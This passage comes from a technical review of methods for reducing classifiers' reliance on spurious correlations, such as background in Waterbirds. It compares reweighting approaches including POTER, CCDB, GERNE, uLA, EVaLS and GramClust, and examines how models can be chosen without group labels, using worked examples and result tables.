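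Jo and colleagues also tested a version of POTER that replaces optimal transport with the distance to the nearest reference images. It scored 76.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.9% for the original. They attribute the difference to crowding, in which many majority images can be close to the same few reference images and a simple distance gives all of them high weights.

On Waterbirds without added noise, POTER's average weights were 10.2 for waterbirds on land, 6.3 for landbirds on water, 1.9 for waterbirds on water and 0.3 for landbirds on land. With these weights, the background rule would still be right for about 64% of the total weight. POTER therefore leaves part of the correlation in place, as CCDB does, and both still perform well.

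### Noise in the minority groups, and POTER's limits

Labelling errors may also be concentrated in the minority groups, for example because unusual images are harder to label. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in those groups and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Method and dataset | 10% of minority labels flipped | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN-RAD, Waterbirds | 88.1% | 72.6% | 7.5% |
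| POTER, Waterbirds | 90.0% | 86.4% | 78.3% |
| KNN-RAD, CelebA | 79.4% | 73.3% | 63.7% |
| POTER, CelebA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.8% |

Flipping 60% of the minority-group labels in Waterbirds changes only about 144 of the 4,795 training labels, but it leaves most images in those groups mislabeled. Correcting labels based on similar images can then turn a right label into a wrong one.

POTER's advantage did not hold on CivilComments with 30% of labels flipped at random, where it scored 63.1% and AFR scored 63.3%. Jo and colleagues suggest that the main imbalance in that dataset is between toxic and non-toxic comments, and AFR corrects for class size.

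POTER also needs some group labels, which it uses to build the reference set and choose settings. The Waterbirds reference set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. The method still reached 89.8% with a tenth of the reference images. It also reached 89.3% when it used the whole validation set as the reference and ignored group labels, but that validation set has balanced backgrounds, and most real ones would not.

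The reference set also differed between experiments. When the noise was spread over all groups, the researchers used equal numbers of majority and minority examples from each class instead of minority examples alone. In practice, we may not know which kind of noise the data contain.

### Several nuisances at once

Weights that remove one spurious correlation can leave another in place, and the classifier may then do worse on some images than it did before. Li, Evtimov and colleagues named this problem in their 2023 paper, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*.

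Suppose the background and a nearby object each match the label in 90% of images, the bird's shape matches it in 85%, and the three are independent given the label. The best classifier for these data adds up the evidence from each, which is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for both the background and the object, and log(0.85/0.15) = 1.7 for the shape.

On images where only the object is misleading, the background and the object cancel, so the classifier relies on the shape and is right 85% of the time. Reweighting the data to remove the correlation with the background makes the classifier ignore the background, which had been offsetting the object. The object then outweighs the shape, and accuracy on these images falls to 0%, even though the object is no more predictive than before.

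The same pattern appeared with Park and colleagues' digits on two-coloured backgrounds, where the classifier that had learned not to use the left background colour relied on the right one instead.

Reweighting can also change the second correlation. Suppose the object matches the label in 800 of the 900 images with the usual background and in all 100 images with the unusual one. Balancing the backgrounds raises the object's agreement with the label from 90% to 94%. If the object instead matches in 850 of the 900 and 50 of the 100, the same weights lower the agreement from 90% to 72%. Removing one spurious correlation can therefore strengthen or weaken another, depending on how often both features fail to match the label in the same images.

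Some results with two misleading features are more encouraging. On UrbanCars, FG-CCDB lost far less accuracy than ERM when both the background and a nearby object were misleading. Bayat and colleagues report that MAT was almost perfect on simulated data with two nuisances. But in their equation as printed, both nuisances follow the same hidden attribute, which would make them behave more like one.

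### Difficulty scores follow the nuisance

A second nuisance is hard to find because a network's errors mostly reflect whichever feature it learns fastest. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that the same problem affects scores of training example difficulty, such as EL2N. EL2N measures the gap between the predicted probabilities and the true label.

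For a simplified network, they prove that a nuisance dominates the loss early in training if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the nuisance and the core feature, and α is the share of majority examples. With 95% majority examples, the nuisance has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. Every majority example then has an expected loss below log 2, the loss of a model that is undecided between two classes, and every minority example has a loss above it. This holds whether the bird itself is easy or hard to recognise.

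*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also finds that training favours the shortcut, in a different simplified problem. But it describes many remedies' assumptions about feature learning, including that networks learn the nuisance faster, as "tenuous".

Fazla and Hashemi tested the scores by using them to select 10% of the training images, then training an ordinary classifier on that subset. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

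| Images kept | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Lowest EL2N | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| Highest EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's selection | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Keeping the most difficult images worked well on Waterbirds, where many of them are probably minority examples. It did worse than random selection on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, possibly because a subset made up mostly of minority examples reverses the spurious correlation.

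Their remedy computes two scores for each image: a nuisance score for how difficult its nuisance is, and a core score for how difficult its core features are. It first trains a biased network, giving more weight to the images it already fits well, and uses each image's average loss during this stage as the nuisance score. It then trains a second network with a logit adjustment based on the first, so that the second relies more on the core features. The average loss during this stage is the core score. The method selects images with a high nuisance score first, then uses the core score to choose the rest.

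On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy to 91.9%, from 81.2% for a class-balanced ERM model trained on all the data, but lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%. For the 100 images with the most difficult core features, the core scores were also very similar to those from a model trained on the birds alone (cosine similarity 0.92). But the method uses a single score for all spurious features, so a strong one could still hide a weaker one.

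## How is a model chosen without group labels?

Every method described so far has settings that researchers must choose, such as when to stop training, how unequal the weights should be and where to cap them. If the validation set has group labels, researchers can choose these settings by worst-group accuracy. Otherwise they need another score, because average accuracy can favour models that rely on the shortcut.

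### How much the choice matters

Using group labels only to select a model may improve worst-group accuracy as much as many reweighting methods do. Tsirigotis and colleagues list two sets of published results for ordinary training (ERM). Worst-group accuracy is 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA without group labels in validation, and 86.7% and 77.8% with them. These figures come from different papers, so other details of training may explain part of the gap. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was almost the same, at 97.3% without group labels and 97.6% with them, so it would not have helped much in finding the better model.

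Stopping time can make a large difference to worst-group accuracy. In *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022) ran Just Train Twice on CelebA without early stopping and got a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%, compared with the published 81.1%. They report that the published version stopped at around the third pass through the data, which gave it a lower average accuracy (88.0% compared with 93.6%). They consider this a poor trade-off, so the best stopping time also depends on how much average accuracy we are willing to lose.

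The best correction strength also depends on the dataset. Tsirigotis and colleagues searched over values of η, the strength of uLA's logit adjustment, and chose 1.0 for Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority examples and 3.0 for Waterbirds. Because η multiplies a logarithm, a value of 3 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 729 to 1. The best values of AFR's γ and CCDB's limit T also vary by dataset.

Sometimes the best choice is to leave the model uncorrected. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, refit the last layer of an ERM network on equal numbers of images that the network had classified correctly and incorrectly. This raised worst-group accuracy from 71.3% to 86.9% when 95% of the birds in Waterbirds were on their usual background, but lowered it from 84.4% to 79.7% when only 70% were. Someone who doesn't know the nuisance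 doesn't know which case applies to their data.

### How group labels enter through validation

Despite its title, *Annotation-Free Group Robustness* uses worst-group validation accuracy to choose how many images to select. Ghaznavi and colleagues point out that choosing the best γ for AFR on each dataset gives AFR extra information about the strength of the spurious correlation. Their own method probably gets a similar advantage from how it chooses the number of images.

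Group labels can also influence model selection through settings borrowed from earlier work. Roburin and colleagues note that EIIL and GEORGE used the settings from the original group DRO paper instead of tuning their own. But the group DRO researchers had tuned those settings on validation data with true group labels.

ProME uses annotated validation data more heavily. Wang and colleagues save several versions of the network during training, including the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy so far. They replace each version's last layer with a new one fit on the validation set, giving every group the same total weight. They then keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on that set.

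Refitting comes before ranking because a network can have good features but a poor last layer. Ranking by accuracy before refitting could discard the network that would be best afterwards. This is plausible, given how much refitting improved ERM networks in experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues.

ProME ranks each new last layer on the same images used to fit it, which is a weakness. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, while a standard ResNet-50 gives each image 2,048 features, so a linear layer can usually fit every label. Only the penalty on large coefficients stops all the versions from scoring close to 100%. Wang and colleagues choose the strength of this penalty by cross-validation, but then refit on the full validation set and rank the results there. Ranking by the cross-validated scores would be more reliable.

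### When inferred groups pick the wrong model

Methods that avoid group labels in validation replace the true groups with inferred ones. Suppose the validation set, like the earlier example, has 1,000 images, with 450 majority and 50 minority images in each class. We are choosing between a shortcut model that follows the background and a core model that classifies 85% of every group correctly. As before, the shortcut model has the higher average accuracy, but the core model scores higher when accuracy is averaged over the true groups.

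Now suppose we infer the groups and mistakenly put 150 of each class's majority images in the minority cell. That cell then contains 200 images, and the shortcut model classifies 150 of them correctly. It scores 75% there and 100% on the 300 images left in the majority cell, so its average over the two cells is 87.5%. If the misplaced images are no harder than the rest, the core model still scores 85%, so we would choose the shortcut model again.

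| Score | Shortcut model | Core model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all images | 90% | 85% |
| Average over true groups | 50% | 85% |
| Average over inferred groups | 87.5% | 85% |
| Lowest accuracy in any inferred group | 75% | 85% |

The choice changes once more than 116 of the 450 majority images (about 26%) are misplaced. This threshold is low because the minority cell is small. Using the lowest accuracy in any cell is safer in this example, because we would choose the wrong model only if more than 283 images were misplaced.

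These limits are optimistic if the misplaced images are birds that are hard to recognise. Suppose only 50 majority images in each class are misplaced, but the core model gets all of them wrong. It then scores 42.5% in the minority cell and about 96% in the majority cell, for an average of 69%. The shortcut model scores 50% and 100%, for an average of 75%, so both its worst-cell accuracy and its average are higher. Hard-to-recognise birds are likely to be misplaced if the model used to infer the groups has learned some core features, because its errors will then include many of them.

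### Cells from a biased model

uLA forms its validation groups using its linear probe, the same biased model that sets its logit adjustment. With K classes, the score is

(1/K²) · Σ (accuracy on validation images with true label y and biased prediction b),

where the sum runs over all pairs of y and b. On Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds that the biased model classifies as landbirds stand in for waterbirds on land. Tsirigotis and colleagues compute this score after each pass through the training data and keep the best version. They also use it to compare 64 combinations of settings, or 128 for Waterbirds.

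For Waterbirds and CelebA, models are chosen by the lowest accuracy in any cell instead of the average, because this was found to work better with few classes. With many classes, some cells would contain almost no images. If a validation set of 10,000 images has ten classes and 1% minority examples, its 100 minority images are spread over 90 cells, so a single mistake could reduce a cell's accuracy to zero.

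The score assumes that the biased model's predictions follow the nuisance. One way to check this is to measure how well a linear classifier trained on the probe's self-supervised features predicts the label when the nuisance is uncorrelated with it. Accuracy was 27.0% on Coloured MNIST and 36.5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, both with 1% minority examples (chance is 10%), and 75.4% on CelebA (chance is 50%). All three classifiers had therefore learned something about the label itself, so the cells are not pure nuisance groups.

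Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the score on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority examples. They trained models with many settings and measured the correlation between each model's validation score and its average test accuracy across the true groups. The correlation was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89) when the biased model was a linear probe on a self-supervised network, and 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) when they trained the whole biased network on the labels. The intervals overlap slightly. These correlations suggest the score is useful for ranking models, but they don't measure how much accuracy we lose by using it in place of the true groups.

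The researchers explain the lower correlation by noting that a network trained fully on the labels can fit the whole training set. If it also predicts nearly every validation label correctly, almost no validation images remain in the cells where label and prediction differ. The score then reflects ordinary accuracy, which favors models that rely on the shortcut.

### Environments inferred from an ERM model

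In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) use an ordinary ERM model to infer groups. Their method, *Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling* (EVaLS), randomly splits the validation set in half. It fits a new last layer on one half and chooses settings on the other.

EVaLS takes the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss images of each class from the first half and refits the last layer on them. The high-loss images should be mostly minority examples and the low-loss images mostly majority examples. The researchers prove that if the model's scores follow a normal distribution in each group, and vary more in the minority group, some choice of cut-offs gives equal numbers from both groups. But the proof doesn't give the cut-offs, which may differ for high and low losses. EVaLS therefore uses the same k for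 both and must choose it by validation.

To choose k, EVaLS uses EIIL to divide the second half into two environments where the relationship between the ERM model's predictions and the label differs as much as possible. It then splits each environment by class and keeps the value of k that gives the highest accuracy on the worst-performing subset.

This works only if the environments contain different shares of minority examples. Ghaznavi and colleagues call the difference in these shares within a class the *group shift*. It averaged 28.7 percentage points on datasets with spurious correlations. With a shift of that size, one environment in the example above might have 2% minority examples and the other 30.7%. The shortcut model would then score 69.3% in the worse environment, and we would choose the core model, which scores 85%.

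In the smaller class of CivilComments, however, the group shift was only 0.8 points, and in two of the three classes of MultiNLI it was 1.1 and 1.9 points. With a shift that small, the shortcut model would score about 89% in both environments and be selected. The researchers therefore don't use EVaLS on these datasets. They suggest that the group attributes there don't predict the label well and so have little effect on the ERM model's output.

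EIIL can do much better on simple data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that EIIL's environments agreed with the true spurious groups for over 95% of examples in a version of Coloured MNIST. The quality of the inferred groups therefore varies widely between datasets, and we can't measure it without the group labels we are trying to avoid using.

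Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the spurious features. Ghaznavi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim only to reduce a trained model's reliance on its shortcuts. Their method still assumes that the ERM model's errors come mainly from a shortcut. If the model already relied on the core features, its errors would mostly be hard or mislabelled images, and the inferred environments would separate those images from the rest instead.

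### Clusters and cross-mistakes

Roburin and colleagues' method, GramClust, infers groups from the general appearance of an image. It trains a network on the task for a short time, then computes a *Gram matrix* from the network's features for each image. If φ is a table with one row for each position in the image and one column for each feature, the Gram matrix is

G = φᵀφ / (number of positions).

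Each entry of G measures how strongly two features occur together, averaged over all positions. The matrix therefore describes textures and colours but not where they appear. It should capture a forest or a lake better than the shape of a bird, although feathers have texture and colour too.

GramClust divides the training images into clusters with similar Gram matrices. It treats each combination of cluster and class as a pseudo-group and runs group DRO on these pseudo-groups. It then assigns the validation images to the same clusters and chooses the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst pseudo-group.

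Both GramClust and EVaLS have versions that use the true groups to choose settings. The results for Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars are worst-group accuracies. COCO-on-Places consists of images of ten kinds of object pasted onto scenes, and its results are accuracies on test images with random backgrounds.

| Method and dataset | Settings chosen with inferred groups | Settings chosen with true groups |
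|---|---|---|
| EVaLS, Waterbirds | 88.4% ± 3.1 | 89.4% ± 0.3 |
| EVaLS, CelebA | 85.3% ± 0.4 | 84.6% ± 1.6 |
| EVaLS, UrbanCars | 82.1% ± 0.9 | 83.5% ± 1.7 |
| GramClust, Waterbirds | 85.3% ± 1.1 | 85.3% ± 1.1 |
| GramClust, CelebA | 80.3% ± 1.9 | 77.9% ± 2.2 |
| GramClust, COCO-on-Places | 73.2% ± 0.3 | 72.4% ± 0.4 |

EVaLS loses at most 1.4 points when the model is chosen without the true groups, which is within the variation between runs. Its results on Waterbirds vary much more without the true groups, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points compared with 0.3 when they are used, although each figure comes from only three runs. A user who trains one model could therefore lose more than the averages suggest.

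GramClust did at least as well with inferred groups as with true ones, but this doesn't mean that inferred groups are better. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the settings in the right-hand column come from the original group DRO paper, where they were chosen with true groups but for a different method. Tuning GramClust with true groups might have given better results.

Wang and colleagues list XRM among the methods that need no group labels in validation. It infers groups from the mistakes that two networks make on each other's data. Like cross-fitting in NuRD, this avoids judging a network on examples it has memorised. But a network can also make mistakes on mislabelled or unclear images, so the majority images placed in the minority cell may again be the hard ones.

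### What the validation set reveals

The standard Waterbirds validation set contains hidden group information, because half of each type of bird is on the unusual background. A model that classifies birds by background would have an average accuracy of 95% on the training set but only 50% on the validation set. Average validation accuracy can therefore reveal the shortcut without group labels.

Published averages for Waterbirds often hide poor accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Their test set, like the validation set, is balanced by background. If it also has about the same share of waterbirds, each group makes up at least 11% of the images, and a 40% error rate on even the smallest group would limit the plain average to 95.6% or less. The published average must therefore weight the groups differently, presumably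 by how common they are in training. If Liu and colleagues used the same kind of average in validation, this would help explain why selecting by average accuracy worked so badly for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds.

The balance also makes inferred groups look more reliable than they would be in practice. GramClust's clusters matched the true background for 93.4% of the Waterbirds validation images. If these errors are equally likely in every group, about 93% of the images in the minority cells really are minority examples. With the same error rate in a validation set of 95% majority examples, only 43% would be. The shortcut model's average over the cells would then be about 79%, still below the core model's 85%. With 99% majority examples, the shortcut model would average 94% and score higher than the core model.

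The 93.4% figure may also depend on background labels. Roburin and colleagues used those labels to compare layers of the network and found that one of the deepest layers matched the backgrounds best. Their main experiments use that layer. If the comparison guided their choice, they used group labels to design the method, though not for its final tuning.

The balanced validation set in Waterbirds helps EVaLS even more, because EVaLS also fits its last layer to half of that set. Refitting on a random sample of those images would remove most of the correlation between bird and background. The CelebA results are stronger evidence for EVaLS, GramClust and uLA, because CelebA's standard splits are not balanced by hair colour and gender.

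At the other extreme, a validation set may have no examples of some groups. In Tsirigotis and colleagues' robot-arm task, the validation set lacks the same combinations of shape and colour as the training set. They point out that true group labels then give no advantage in choosing a model, because accuracy can't be measured on missing images. The validation set therefore needs examples of every group too, although the missing ones could come from a separate source.

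### Using one biased model for weights and validation

uLA uses the same biased model to correct the training data and to choose the final model, so an error in the biased model can affect both steps without lowering the score. Suppose that, in the example with 450 majority and 50 minority images per class, the biased model follows the shape of the bird instead of the background. Its predictions are right 85% of the time, regardless of background. Correcting for these predictions would remove the shape's usefulness and leave the background predictive.

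This mistake would then raise the validation score. A model that uses the shape would be right on every image where the biased prediction matches the label and wrong on all the others, so it would average 50% across the cells. A model that uses the background would score 90% in every cell. A high score can therefore mean that the method has removed the core feature.

GramClust also uses the same clusters for training and validation. EVaLS uses different procedures for the two steps, but both depend on the same ERM model. A separate model for validation would help only if it made different mistakes, but two networks trained on the same labels may well learn the same spurious feature.

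uLA has a further problem because the settings in its search include how long to train the biased model. Each run can therefore have different validation cells, and its score depends on the biased model as well as the final one. Suppose one run has a biased model that follows the background perfectly and a final model that scores 85% in every cell. Another run has a biased model that predicts every label correctly, so half the cells are empty. If we leave those cells out, a final model that relies on the background scores 90% and wins. The linear probe makes this extreme case unlikely, but smaller differences between biased models could still affect the choice. Fixing the validation cells before the search would make the scores comparable.

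True group labels don't always avoid a shared blind spot, because they may describe only one of several nuisances. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this on images with an object to classify in the top half and a red or green digit or item of clothing in the bottom half. Both the kind of image in the bottom half and its colour were correlated with the class label, but the group labels recorded only the kind of image.

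When colour matched the label in 95% of cases, DFR with these incomplete group labels scored 34.6% lower than DFR with labels for both nuisances. Choosing EVaLS's settings with inferred environments worked better than choosing them with the incomplete groups. The ERM model had learned to use both nuisances, so its predictions contained information about colour that the group labels left out.

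## How close do these methods come to those told the nuisance?

The best way to measure how much nuisance labels help is to run the same algorithm twice, once with the labels and once with a stand-in for them. If nothing else changes, any difference in accuracy comes from replacing the labels. Only a few papers do this. Most compare different algorithms, so their results also reflect how each algorithm weights examples, trains models and selects among them.

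### NuRD and two text methods

Puli and colleagues made this comparison when they replaced NuRD's known nuisance with corrupted images. They ran NuRD's second step as ordinary training on the reweighted data, so the comparison tests the weights and not the mutual information penalty. In training, 90% of the images followed the usual pairing of label and nuisance, and the test data reversed it. The known nuisance was the type of background in Waterbirds and the hospital in the chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an abnormally sized heart. The table shows average test accuracy over ten runs, with standard errors:

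| Source of the weights | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| True nuisance | 87.2% ± 1.0 | 81.7% ± 0.3 |
| Centre masking | 86.9% ± 1.7 | 78.7% ± 0.3 |
| Patch shuffling | 86.9% ± 1.2 | 77.0% ± 1.2 |
| Intensity filtering | 86.9% ± 1.1 | 71.0% ± 1.0 |
| Frequency filtering | 83.5% ± 1.1 | 76.0% ± 0.6 |
| Added random noise | 82.0% ± 2.6 | 69.0% ± 1.9 |
| No weights (ERM) | 68.0% ± 1.9 | 65.3% ± 1.1 |

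On Waterbirds, using three of the four corruptions gave scores within 0.3 points of using the true background. The standard errors are at least a point, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of two or three points. The gap is clearer on the X-rays, where centre masking recovered 82% of the gain from knowing the hospital and the remaining three-point gap is far larger than the standard errors.

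A stand-in for the nuisance also seems easy to find on Waterbirds. Random noise, which Puli and colleagues included only as a baseline, recovered 73% of the gain on Waterbirds and 23% on the X-rays.

They chose settings using validation data weighted to make the label and nuisance independent. They say the corrupted versions had no nuisance labels in the training data, which leaves open whether the validation weights used such labels.

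They also tested two methods for text on HANS, the test set of sentence pairs. *Product of experts* trains the main model alongside a biased one, so that the main model concentrates on what the biased one gets wrong. *Debiased focal loss* uses the biased model to weight the main model's loss. The known nuisances measured how much the two sentences in each pair overlap in words and structure.

Product of experts scored 66.3% with these nuisances and 66.7% with shuffled words. Debiased focal loss scored 69.3% and 68.4%, respectively. ERM scored 63.6%, so knowing the nuisance added only three to six points. Settings for both versions were chosen using 1,000 HANS training examples designed to expose the nuisance.

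### GERNE with three levels of information

*Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) tests its method, GERNE, with nuisance labels for all the data, for the validation set only, and for none of it.

At each training step, GERNE draws two batches with equal numbers from every class. In the biased batch, each nuisance value is as common within a class as it is in the training set. In the less biased batch, the values are closer to equally common. If the losses on the two batches are L_b and L_lb, GERNE minimises

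L_lb + β(L_lb − L_b).

A positive β pushes the network further in the direction that leads from the biased batch to the less biased one. Suppose a nuisance value makes up a share α of its class and there are A possible values. The expected loss is then the same as on a batch where that share is

α + c(β + 1)(1/A − α),

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how much less biased the second batch is. In the example of 1,000 images, 10% of the waterbirds are on land. With c = 0.5, that share stays at 10% if β = −1, rises to 50% if β = 1 and reaches 70% if β = 2. GERNE can therefore leave the data as they are, balance them exactly or give minority examples more than an equal share.

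Without nuisance labels, GERNE trains an ordinary classifier and splits each class into two pseudo-groups, the images on which the classifier is least confident and the rest. Suppose 40% of the first pseudo-group and 5% of the second are minority examples. Mixing the two can't produce a batch with more than 40% minority examples, but GERNE can extrapolate by subtracting some of the second pseudo-group's loss. Weighting the first pseudo-group's loss by 1.29 and the second's by −0.29 has the same effect as training on a batch with 50% minority examples.

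The next table gives results on three datasets, with standard deviations over three runs. In the face dataset, the labels are young and old, the nuisance is gender, and the score covers only minority examples. The scores for the other two datasets are averages over all groups.

| Dataset and share of minority examples | ERM | GERNE without nuisance labels | GERNE with nuisance labels |
|---|---|---|---|
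| Coloured MNIST, 0.5% | 35.2% ± 3.5 | 77.3% ± 0.2 | 77.8% ± 0.9 |
| Coloured MNIST, 5% | 82.2% ± 0.7 | 91.0% ± 0.1 | 92.2% ± 0.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 23.1% ± 1.3 | 39.9% ± 0.5 | 45.3% ± 0.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 39.4% ± 0.6 | 56.5% ± 0.3 | 62.4% ± 0.3 |
| Faces, 0.5% | 56.7% ± 2.7 | 70.9% ± 0.6 | 77.1% ± 0.9 |

Removing the labels lowered GERNE's score by about a point or less on Coloured MNIST but by five to six points on the other two datasets, where it still achieved 70% to 80% of the gain over ERM that it made with labels.

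Asaad and colleagues separated the value of training labels from that of validation labels on three other datasets. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Nuisance labels available | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 90.2% ± 0.2 | 92.0% ± 0.2 | 74.7% ± 0.2 |
| Validation only | 90.2% ± 0.4 | 86.3% ± 0.1 | 71.0% ± 0.3 |
| Neither | 89.9% ± 0.7 | 74.2% ± 2.5 | 63.1% ± 0.2 |
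| Neither, with ERM | 69.1% ± 4.7 | 57.6% ± 0.8 | 63.2% ± 1.2 |

On CelebA, removing the training labels lowered GERNE's score by 5.7 points, and removing the validation labels lowered it by another 12. On CivilComments the corresponding drops were 3.7 and 7.9 points, which left GERNE no better than ERM. The score on Waterbirds hardly changed, which Asaad and colleagues attribute to the dataset's balanced validation set.

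The figures in the top row are probably too high, because Asaad and colleagues write that when they had labels for both sets, they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set. The training labels may therefore add less than 5.7 and 3.7 points.

### Inferred groups in other algorithms

Zhao and Zhang also used the pseudo-groups that FG-CCDB infers in place of the true groups in group DRO and DFR. The scores for the two artificial datasets, which have 5% minority examples, are average accuracies on unbiased test data. The other scores are worst-group accuracies.

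| Algorithm | Groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | true | 91.4% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 57.3% |
| Group DRO | inferred | 88.5% | 85.2% | 84.1% | 55.7% |
| DFR | true | 92.9% | 88.3% | not reported | not reported |
| DFR | inferred | 91.5% | 85.9% | not reported | not reported |
| FG-CCDB | true | 91.8% | 89.1% | 98.3% | 78.5% |
| FG-CCDB | inferred | 90.6% | 89.2% | 98.2% | 78.1% |

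Using inferred groups instead of true ones never lowered the score by more than 3.7 points. The choice of algorithm mattered far more on the artificial datasets, where FG-CCDB beat group DRO by 14 and 21 points when both used the same true groups. The FG-CCDB rows give the cleanest comparison between inferred and true groups. The group DRO and DFR results with true groups on Waterbirds and CelebA match figures that Kirichenko and colleagues published earlier, so some of the difference in those rows may come from how each team trained its networks.

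Even when group labels don't raise worst-group accuracy, they can still improve accuracy on the other groups. On CelebA, for example, they raised FG-CCDB's average accuracy by 3.4 points.

### Results across methods

The results below come from the December 2025 version of the CCDB paper by Zhao and colleagues, except those for FG-CCDB, which come from Zhao and Zhang. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first three datasets. For Coloured MNIST, it gives average accuracy on unbiased test data after training with 0.5% minority examples.

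| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | yes | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.7% | 63.1% |
| SELF | no | yes | 93.0% ± 0.3 | 83.9% ± 0.9 | 79.1% ± 2.1 | not reported |
| ERM | no | no | 72.6% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 35.2% ± 3.5 |
| uLA | no | no | 86.1% ± 1.5 | 86.5% ± 3.7 | not reported | 75.1% ± 0.8 |
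| XRM | no | no | 86.1% | 88.5% | 70.1% | not reported |
| CCDB | no | no | 90.5% ± 0.3 | 85.3% ± 0.3 | 75.0% ± 0.3 | 83.2% ± 2.2 |
| FG-CCDB | no | no | 90.6% ± 0.2 | 89.2% ± 0.2 | 78.5% ± 0.4 | 89.0% ± 0.5 |

CCDB scores about a point below group DRO on Waterbirds and 3.6 points below it on CelebA, but slightly above it on CivilComments and 20 points above it on Coloured MNIST. FG-CCDB closes the gap on CelebA. SELF has the highest scores on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it uses group labels to choose its settings.

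In December 2025, Zhao and colleagues claimed that their experiments showed CCDB was superior to methods that rely on nuisance labels. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they more cautiously call CCDB "competitive with methods that rely on bias supervision", which describes these results better.

### How a method without labels can win

Anyone who has nuisance labels can ignore them and run CCDB, so the best possible method with labels is at least as good as the best one without. A 20-point lead over group DRO means only that group DRO is a poor way to use the labels on Coloured MNIST. Asaad and colleagues scored higher than group DRO on this task, at 77.7%, with a much simpler method that uses the labels to sample every group equally often.

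One difficulty for group DRO is the number of groups. Ten digits and ten colours make 100 groups, 90 of which contain minority examples. In Asaad and colleagues' version, the training set has 55,000 images but only 249 minority examples, an average of fewer than three for each of those 90 groups. A network can memorise three images, after which their loss is close to zero and group DRO gives them little weight. GERNE without labels has only two pseudo-groups per digit, so it can pool about 25 minority examples per digit.

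Small groups can't be the whole explanation, because equal sampling used the same 100 groups. Group DRO also minimises the loss on the worst group, while the score on Coloured MNIST averages over all groups. Tsirigotis and colleagues show that this average can be treated as the class-balanced accuracy of a classifier that predicts the label and the nuisance together, and from this they derive logit adjustment rather than group DRO.

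Group DRO had a similar problem on UrbanCars, where it received labels for both shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. When both were misleading, its accuracy fell by 16.4 points, to about 75%, while FG-CCDB's fell by 4.9 points, to about 88%. Zhao and Zhang report that at least 90.25% of the training images in each class agree with the shortcuts. We would expect this share if each shortcut were right 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both would then be misleading in only one image in 400.

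### Where a gap comes from

Poorly inferred groups are the most obvious cause of a gap, but even a few correctly identified minority examples can help a lot. Asaad and colleagues varied how many images GERNE put in the low-confidence pseudo-groups on Coloured MNIST with 0.5% minority examples. At the strictest setting, these pseudo-groups held about 28 images, all minority examples, and accuracy was still about 70%, compared with 35% for ERM. They tuned β on test accuracy, so the 70% is optimistic. When they put 1% of the images in these pseudo-groups, fewer than 40% of those images were minority examples, and GERNE needed a larger β to compensate.

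How a method turns the groups into weights also matters. On the faces, GERNE with true labels scored 69.8% when it only balanced the groups and 77.1% when Asaad and colleagues tuned the extrapolation. That 7.3-point difference is larger than the 6.2 points gained from having the labels. Without labels, GERNE scored 70.9%, slightly higher than plain balancing with them. But this score covers only minority examples, so it doesn't penalize extra emphasis on them. Weights may also fail to balance the groups at all, as Qiu and colleagues found on CelebA.

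Two ways of balancing the same groups can also give very different networks. Asaad and colleagues' baselines include sampling rare groups more often and multiplying their loss, both with true group labels. On Waterbirds, sampling scored 77.7% and weighting 86.9%. On CivilComments, sampling did better, scoring 73.3% to weighting's 65.3%. These differences of eight or nine points come from optimisation, since neither method had to infer the groups.

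*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds the same sensitivity in a small image transformer trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. Discarding examples from large groups, repeating examples from small ones and weighting the loss led to very different worst-group accuracies for both ERM and DFR, though average accuracy barely changed.

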